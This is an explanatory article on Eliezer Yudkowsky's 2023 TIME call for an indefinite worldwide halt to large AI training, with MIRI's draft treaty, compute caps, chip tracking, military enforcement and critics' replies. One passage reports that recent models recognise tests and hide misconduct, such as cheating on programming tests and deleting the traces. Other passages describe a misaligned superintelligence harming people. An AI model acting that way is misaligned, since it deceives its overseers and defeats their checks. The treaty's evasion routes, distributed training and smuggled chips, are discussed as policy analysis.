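# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training, militaries included

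## What the article said and why

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) is an opinion piece by the American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky argued that everyone would die if the training of large AI systems continued. He asked governments to stop it worldwide, with no end date and no exemption for armed forces, and to enforce the halt with airstrikes if a country outside the agreement defied it.

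Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page.

Developers train a large AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and run a simple procedure that nudges those numbers, over months, until the program does well on a vast body of text and other data. This computation, called a training run, takes place mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once. A GPU cluster is a large set of these chips linked in one datacenter so that they can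 train a single model. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky did not think any system of 2023 was one, but he feared what larger training runs might produce.

### The letter he would not sign

Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to a milder proposal, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale technological risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, while AI research in general continued. Fortune (2023)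 counted more than 1,100 signatories on the day Yudkowsky's article appeared, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed the letter calling for one. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He also thought it focused on the wrong issue. The signatories warned about "human-competitive" systems and listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation, while Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once AI is smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

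The two sides were closer on the length of the pause than they looked. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It defended the pause as a way to gather political will. Yudkowsky feared the pause would do the opposite, because people who had just heard of the danger, and whose first reaction was that perhaps nobody should build such a thing, would come away believing that six months could fix it.

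### Why six months could not be enough

His argument starts from how little developers know about what they make. The journalist Jakub Kraus explains this step in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out what behaviour they will produce. Training selects for good results, but a system can produce them in training while its aims differ from what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and ended up with people who crave ice cream. "Aims" here means only that a system reliably acts to bring about some result, as a chess engine acts to win.

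In the TIME article, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Engineers might in principle build in concern for human life, he wrote, but they do not know how. He expected people to lose any conflict with such an AI, and compared them to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs. He also did not expect the AI to stay inside computers. He thought it could first act on the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order.

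Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI can't be made safe by failing and trying again, as most engineering is, because the first serious failure would kill the people who would have learned from it. He returned to the point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He opens with the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which no technician could reach once it was on Mars. Engineers could make only the repairs they had provided for before launch.

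More than sixty years separated the first work on AI from the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long. Thirty years is sixty times as long as the six-month pause proposed in the letter. He offered no calculation for the "half", and the history of one research field is a poor guide to how long another will take. But even if the work took only three years, most of it would remain undone after a six-month pause. He also saw no plan for using the time. OpenAI meant to have future AI systems do the alignment research, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

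In arguing for a worldwide halt by governments, Yudkowsky described researchers who privately expect a catastrophe but carry on because each assumes that others would continue without them. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that a partial halt would not be enough. Closing five percent of AI research would buy a little time, he wrote, but would not save five percent of humanity. If datacenters were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill people everywhere else.

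Yudkowsky also argued that, since nobody can tell whether an AI system is aware of itself, companies may at some point create and own minds that ought to have rights. He said explicitly that the extinction argument does not depend on this moral one.

### The demands

In the order in which he made them, Yudkowsky asked for:

1. a moratorium on new large training runs, "indefinite and worldwide", that binds governments and militaries too;
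2. the closure of all large GPU clusters and an end to all large training runs;
3. a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years as training methods become more efficient;
4. once more, no exceptions for governments and militaries;
5. immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad;
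6. the tracking of all GPUs sold;
7. willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement builds one.

He added that diplomats should not present any of this as a contest between nations, and that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

Copies of the article differ at the fourth item. The sentence in TIME is "No exceptions for governments and militaries", which Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* also quotes. Some copies online have "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". The difference matters little because the previous paragraph already rules out all exceptions in every copy.

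Yudkowsky considered one exception. With "infinite freedom to write laws", he wrote, he might let developers train AI systems solely for problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that they did not use text from the internet and stopped short of the level at which a system starts to talk or plan. These conditions would keep the systems narrow. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the law even remotely. He was therefore willing to accept a real loss, whatever medical progress those systems might bring, to avoid disputes about what the rule covered.

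The article has few details for a proposal of this size. Yudkowsky gave no number for a "large" cluster or training run, or for the ceiling. He named no body to inspect datacenters or to judge whether a country had broken the rules. He also set no conditions for ending the halt, although his reasoning implies that somebody would first have to solve the safety problem. The Future of Life Institute did set conditions in a September 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Some of the gaps in Yudkowsky's article are due to haste. He recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that TIME gave him a single day to write it because it would otherwise have stopped being topical.

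Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the halt. In a note dated 31 March 2023, which appears at the end of later copies of the TIME article, he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and now expected everyone to die. His list of demands described what it would take to survive if enough people decided that they wanted to live. Critics who call the demands politically hopeless therefore agree with him on that point. Their complaint is still fair if the article is read as policy advice, because a halt that is never adopted protects nobody, and he had just declined to sign the weaker measure that more people were willing to support.

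### How likely is extinction?

Readers who agree on nearly everything else can judge these demands sane or deranged, depending on how likely they think continued development is to end in extinction. In the article, Yudkowsky called extinction the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI under present conditions, and MIRI (2026) uses almost the same words about catastrophe. Yudkowsky means a probability well above the 51 percent that the phrase could literally mean. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a profile from later in 2023, gives his figure as 99 percent, and according to Kraus, he told a New York Times columnist that the man had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

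A rough calculation shows what the number does. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a halt, *r* the share of that risk which a halt would remove, and *C* the deaths that the halt itself could be expected to cause. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the halt saves lives on balance when

*r* × *p* × 8 billion > *C*.

If the halt works perfectly, so that *r* is 1, a reader who puts *p* at 1 percent expects it to save 80 million lives, and one who puts *p* at 50 percent expects it to save 4 billion. If enforcement also adds a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, the expected toll of that war is 80 million lives. That cancels the entire benefit for the first reader and a fiftieth of it for the second. The 2 percent figure is invented, though Yudkowsky did ask allied countries to accept some risk of nuclear war.

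The two readers also disagree when the medical benefits of AI are considered. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion in thirty years. If advanced AI would have prevented just one in twenty of those deaths, a thirty-year halt would mean 90 million more deaths, which is too many for the reader who puts the risk at 1 percent. The reader who puts it at 50 percent would favour the halt even if AI could have prevented all 1.8 billion.

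Extinction would also prevent all future births, and a person who gives those lives much weight may want a halt even at a 1 percent risk. And *r* is surely below 1, because some country or company might evade the rules. Even so, the case for a halt doesn't depend on the risk being 99 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 or 30 percent and thinks the halt would work has most of the reasons Yudkowsky has.

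Kraus traces the wide disagreement among informed people to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first superhuman system arrives. If the bad answer to each has a probability of 20 percent, the combined risk is 0.8 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 51 percent. A combined risk of 99 percent requires about 99.7 percent on all three. This is only a sketch, because the questions are not independent and it leaves out repetition. If each new system carried a separate 1 percent risk, a hundred of them would carry 63 percent. Still, the calculation shows how certain Yudkowsky needs to be at every step. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of the 2025 book, counts five premises, two of them barely argued. In Reason magazine, Chilson (2026) goes further in *Superintelligent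 AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a chain of thought experiments for an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

The strongest objection to near-certainty of disaster disputes the claim that there is only one try. Developers could use today's AI systems to make the next ones safer, check the result, and repeat with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so trusting the old methods is like trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. They add that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Kraus points out a weakness in this reply: it assumes a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems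 strong enough to be fatal, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect one. If ability rises gradually, much of what developers learn at one level may hold at the next.

Yudkowsky has some evidence for a break. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he points out that the latest models usually recognise when someone is testing them and may hide misconduct, for instance by cheating on a programming test and then deleting the traces. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system knows it is being tested. But researchers caught this cheating in systems too weak to do great harm, which is how the step-by-step approach is supposed to work. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* compared critics on this point to someone who, asked whether the month's paintings will cover the rent, answers that selling paintings brings in money. Everyone agrees that developers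 learn from weaker systems, but nobody has shown whether they learn enough, soon enough. That is a good reason to doubt an estimate of 99 percent, but a poor reason to settle on 1 percent. Kraus, who thinks Yudkowsky's confidence is premature, also writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

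## How the shutdown, the computing cap and chip tracking would work

Yudkowsky aimed most of his demands at chips because he thinks almost everything else that goes into AI is easy to replace. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that if Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer use. A state that refuses datacenters may keep its electricity cheaper for a while, but companies will build them elsewhere.

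A country that stopped alone would gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the two countries might gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, and their paper includes a full draft treaty for a worldwide halt.

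Chips are much harder to replace. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that just three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) also points to severe bottlenecks in the supply chain. China is becoming an exception, with a growing chip industry of its own.

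Training also takes far more chips than running the finished system. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) writes that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. A government can therefore concentrate on large datacenters if it acts before a model is trained, but afterwards it has to find every copy of a file of about one terabyte and every small machine that could run it. Barnett doubts that a country could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted all its copies.

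### Why the cap has to fall

Yudkowsky's ceiling applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP). To see how fast the ceiling would have to fall as training methods improve, suppose a dangerous ability takes *C*₀ FLOP today and the amount halves every *h* years. After *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

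A cap that stayed at *C*₀ would soon let that ability through, so the cap has to follow the same curve down.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. That makes *h* about 3.6 months. To offset this, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 after one year, 10^22 after two and 10^21 after three.

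The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold, and the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by tracking which model has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. The table applies four of the estimates to the same starting cap.

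| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^20 |

After only two years, the highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 400, so legislators could not sensibly write the schedule into law in advance. An agency would have to keep testing new models and adjusting the cap.

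A halt might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the measured progress comes from a few inventions that save more compute as training runs grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers under a cap would miss the further gains in efficiency that come only with larger runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better training data, some of it written by other AI models, and a cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

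### From the cap to the sales register

The cap determines how large a group of chips a government has to watch for. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs almost 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a real training run might use 4 × 10^14 of them. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 290 chips for 100 days. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips cost about $9 million. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 29,000 chips for the same time.

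Intelligence agencies can find the larger of these two projects by its buildings and electricity use, but probably not the smaller one. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. *Is a pause enforceable?* says detection fails at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is trying to hide them. In 100 days, a site of that size could do 35 times the computation that a cap of 10^24 allows.

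Governments need to know who has the chips before anyone assembles them into a cluster, which is why Yudkowsky wants every GPU sale tracked. A buyer of 290 advanced chips would stand out in a complete register of sales. But if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, the same model would take 29 chips after one year and three after two, and a buyer of three chips looks like thousands of others. Tracking can support a cap for a few years at most unless something slows the improvement in training methods.

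### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues supply most of the numbers and institutions missing from the TIME article. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition open to other countries, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. The main limits are:

- no new training run above 10^24 FLOP, and no further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist;
- approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP;
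- supervised facilities for every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s.

These limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The ban therefore starts at less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. A cluster of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody can predict which abilities a run of a given size will produce. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming chips about two and a half times as fast as in the calculation above. Small clusters can therefore stay outside the system, at least with the training methods of 2025.

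Countries would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Big datacenters could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a supervised building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the datacenter, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

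Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would monitor the chips in datacenters with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also use slow cables between chips to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run, because chips exchange far more data during training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Either country could also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, a procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

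The draft is milder than the TIME article in one important way. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems under supervision. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement would already have its chips and might build a superintelligence before others could intervene. Without chips or factories, it might need a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time to make the treaty easier to adopt and to keep the benefits of current AI.

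The draft goes further by also restricting research. Countries would have to forbid or control work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the group is small enough to monitor even though, as Yudkowsky argues, any one of them may be replaceable.

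They thought this necessary because the cap would fall. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in two years, and an unsupervised cluster of 16 H100s could train it in about a week. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would remain in force only if both the United States and China agreed.

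Unlike Yudkowsky, Scher and colleagues also suggest when the halt might end. Their conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They think this may take decades, and say that even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, though not by enough.

### Ways around the limits

Evasion through better algorithms is the hardest to stop, because a research ban has to control what people think about and tell one another. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at their assumed rate. Barnett adds that a ban on human research would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing systems could not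 obviously contribute much to building a superintelligence. Their proposal would let people keep running those systems partly for that reason, which becomes weaker the longer governments wait.

Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the treaty's original definition of a cluster allowed this, and that the drafters added the memory limit in response. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or assign the search to intelligence agencies. He concedes that a capable opponent might evade the internet providers, and that a lower size limit would make inspections more intrusive.

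Some chips would never appear in a register. Smuggled chips leave few records, and Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Krueger (2026) is more optimistic. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, he and his co-authors calculate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. But for every million chips, the missing 0.1 percent is 1,000, more than three times as many as a run of 10^24 FLOP takes. Most of them might sit in small lots with unconnected owners, but the danger depends on how many chips one group can gather, which the percentage does not measure.

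MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed even if some countries refuse to join, as long as it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible while chip production remains so concentrated, but it would become less plausible if China or anyone else built a complete supply chain outside the agreement.

### Surveillance and lost benefits

Critics also object that a worldwide ban would need worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union then cooperated to limit their spread despite being hostile to each other, and inspectors did not have to supervise everyone's daily life. Under a ban on superintelligence, most people would only have to avoid spending billions of dollars on smuggled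 chips and an illegal datacenter.

The nuclear comparison shows that rivals can jointly control a dangerous technology, though not perfectly. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and they think even one superintelligence would be too many. The "billions of dollars" figure also holds only if training stays expensive. The chips for a run at the treaty's limit cost about $9 million, and better methods keep lowering the cost. Scher and colleagues think that if progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they reject monitoring those as morally undesirable. Their research ban is meant to avoid that outcome, but it would mean monitoring AI researchers instead.

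They admit that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise AI hardware, but argue that the present course is worse because a few people, perhaps one to ten, might end up controlling a superintelligence. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, but it gives those who doubt it less reason to accept new police powers.

Under the treaty, people could keep using current AI systems, and researchers could keep building specialised ones for medicine, materials science and industry. The technical body could also allow medical training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would protect more medical work than Yudkowsky insisted on protecting in 2023. The halt would still delay any cure that depends on a more capable general-purpose system, possibly by decades, and Scher and colleagues list this among its drawbacks. They also accept that the United States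 would give up its lead in AI.

### Proposals in 2026

Parts of the idea had reached American politics by the end of 2026. Yudkowsky recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the backers of a proposed national ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion. He objected that datacenters abroad would be just as dangerous. They later added a provision to stop GPU exports to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his objection may have had some effect. He does not name the bill. The provision would pressure other countries by restricting their supply of new chips, but it could not take back the chips they already have.

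In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says many people dismissed it as a gesture. Two months later, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on datacenters. Krueger reads the elections as support for a pause on AI itself, and he also cites opinion polls. The ballot measures are weak evidence of such support because opposition to a datacenter may also come from worry about electricity bills.

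Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium", nearly what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023, and agrees with him that a ban on new datacenters is not enough. Unlike Yudkowsky, he would have manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. A smuggler who stole these chips could not train AI on them, so governments would have less need to watch each one. Governments would still have to find the chips that companies have already bought, which a secret project would use.

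Barnett advises governments that do not want a halt now but might later to begin tracking chips and keep production concentrated, which they could do at fairly low cost. Otherwise, smuggling and better algorithms may remove that option. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty also begins with the United States and China each tracking the hardware in their own territory.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed outside testing of the leading laboratories' models and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Each wait would be shorter than the six months Yudkowsky rejected as too little in 2023, but developers would have to wait again with each new generation.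 The power to block training comes closest to Yudkowsky's demands. However, Amodei would have governments stop the runs they judge risky, while Yudkowsky wanted them to stop every large run because he thinks nobody can tell which ones are safe.

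## No exemption for militaries, and force against countries that refuse

A government that stops its companies from training large models may still want to train some for its own army. Yudkowsky ruled that out twice in the TIME article. On his premise, nobody in an army or a company knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, so an army that built one could not make it obey or use it as a weapon. He called it a technology that "can have no true owner".

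Yudkowsky also had China in mind. If the United States closed its commercial clusters but let the Pentagon keep training, Chinese officials would see American chips and researchers move into a secret programme. They would want one too, and the halt would soon bind only companies.

Both arguments are most persuasive to people who already believe that nobody could control such a system. An official who thinks the army could control it will see the ban as giving up a decisive weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that mutual restraint is implausible because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that a halt is supposed to prevent. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They were criticising a voluntary halt, but a compulsory one has the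 same problem, since governments would first have to agree to bind their own armies.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow existing and specialised AI systems, including for military use. Armies would therefore still have a good deal of AI, but they would give up the more capable general-purpose systems that come next.

### Inspecting military sites

Scher and colleagues don't exempt armed forces either. Governments would promise to keep to the training limits themselves and impose them on companies. But inspectors could use more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreigners. Some armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of datacenters that exceed the treaty's size limit for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues say the coalition must still get the information it needs, and they leave the leading powers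 to arrange this with each owner. They admit that other members might think this special treatment unfair.

The treaty's short-notice inspections would also apply to military bases. Once the coalition's Executive Council called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser would both have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to allow more than 20 of these inspections a year.

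The council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

If the council blocked an inspection, governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and informers. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies may be unable to see what a rival does inside a military facility. They propose that members offer asylum to whistleblowers, and they hope that people working on a secret project would fear it themselves. Governments might also detect a large project from its electricity use or from chips missing from the register. The draft is weakest against a small project on a closed base, especially in the two countries that could block the inspection.

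### What the enforcement sentences say

In 2023 Yudkowsky covered the use of force in two sentences. In the first, he wanted governments inside the agreement to be "willing" to launch an airstrike on a datacenter in a country outside it, if intelligence showed that the country "is building a GPU cluster". The attack could therefore come before any training run had begun. He wanted governments to fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. He did not say what should happen to a member that cheated.

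In diplomacy, Yudkowsky wants governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Many readers could accept that ranking, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war. But he also says that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such a war to make large training runs less likely, even though a given run might not cause extinction. He treats preventing a run almost like preventing extinction because he thinks nobody can tell beforehand which run will be the fatal one. Someone who thinks that developers can tell, or that the chance from any single run is tiny, has no reason to accept risking nuclear war to prevent one.

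Yudkowsky did not say in the TIME article who would fire the nuclear weapons. In a note on the article dated 31 March 2023, he explained that the allies would bomb the datacenter with conventional weapons, even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He wanted them to accept the risk that the owner would carry out that threat. He had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he added that a conventional missile is enough to destroy a datacenter.

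This explanation fits the article, where an airstrike is the only attack he mentions. It leaves open what the allies would do after a nuclear retaliation, since a promise not to use nuclear weapons first doesn't rule out using them in response. He had asked the allies to risk a war in which both sides would use them.

Scher and colleagues set out a procedure for what they call protective actions. Any member could act on "credible evidence" that anyone, anywhere, was trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in an emergency, it would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change the government.

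Yudkowsky wrote only about countries outside the agreement, but under this draft members could also attack one another. They would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack, though a government seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its datacenter. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

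### A threat meant to go unused

Yudkowsky hopes that no airstrike ever takes place. He compares the threat to ordinary law, where people know they can avoid prison by paying their taxes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wants the force behind the ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows it will lose its datacenter has little reason to spend billions of dollars building it.

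The threat therefore has to be public and plain. Yudkowsky cites a view that Hitler misjudged Britain's commitment to Poland in 1939 because he read polite diplomatic language as weakness, and says Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. In the note of March 2023 he imagined Britain, the United States and China confronting Russia over a large cluster. If the three would bomb the cluster whatever Russia threatened, Russia needs to know that before it starts building. He pointed out that this holds even if the three are wrong about the danger, because Russia has to plan around what they will do.

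His 2026 example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he thinks diplomats should tell it sincerely that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since it would not survive the consequences, but he would not let fear of a nuclear strike stop the attack.

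Whether anyone believes such a threat depends on how dangerous the allies think the datacenter is. Let *q* be the chance that leaving it alone ends in extinction, *w* the chance that bombing it starts a nuclear war, and *d* the share of humanity that the war would kill. If only people now alive count, bombing costs fewer lives on average when

*q* > *w* × *d*.

Suppose the chance of nuclear retaliation is one half. If a war with North Korea would kill 20 million people, or 0.25 percent of humanity, the allies should strike when *q* is above about one in 800. If a war with Russia would kill half of humanity, they should strike only when *q* is above one in four. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why North Korea is the easier example. Leaders with modest fears about AI might bomb a North Korean datacenter, and North Korea would know it. Russia would believe the same threat only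 if it thought the allies' leaders had come much closer to Yudkowsky's own estimate.

If the allies let one country break the ban, others would probably follow, so *q* must include the risk that the whole arrangement collapses, which makes it higher than the risk from a single cluster.

### The precedent of Osirak

Yudkowsky's precedent for such an attack is the June 1981 Israeli airstrike that destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. He wrote in the March 2023 note that without the airstrike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

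Historians disagree about that. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 article in International Security, which drew on Iraqi sources, found mixed effects. Iraq lost its reactor and had to take a slower, harder technical route. But it had no organised weapons programme before the attack, and the attack led it to start one in secret. Ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter had earlier questioned whether the reactor was much of a threat, since it was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and Iraq would have had to hide the work from French staff and international inspectors. Others credit the attack with setting Iraq back by years. So Yudkowsky may be right about 1990, but the case also suggests that bombing can lead a country to replace an open project with a secret one and pursue it with more determination.

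A bombed country might react the same way with AI, by hiding its remaining chips in small buildings. It would have a harder time than Iraq did, though, as long as the coalition controlled the supply of new chips. Iraq could hire more physicists, but hardly any country can make its own advanced GPUs.

Osirak also differs from the 2023 proposal in ways that weaken it as a precedent. Israel, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked Iraq, which had, whereas the proposal would have a treaty's members use force against an outsider. Israel attacked by surprise, so the strike is little evidence of whether an announced threat would have worked. Israel claimed self-defence, as Scher and colleagues would have their coalition do, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

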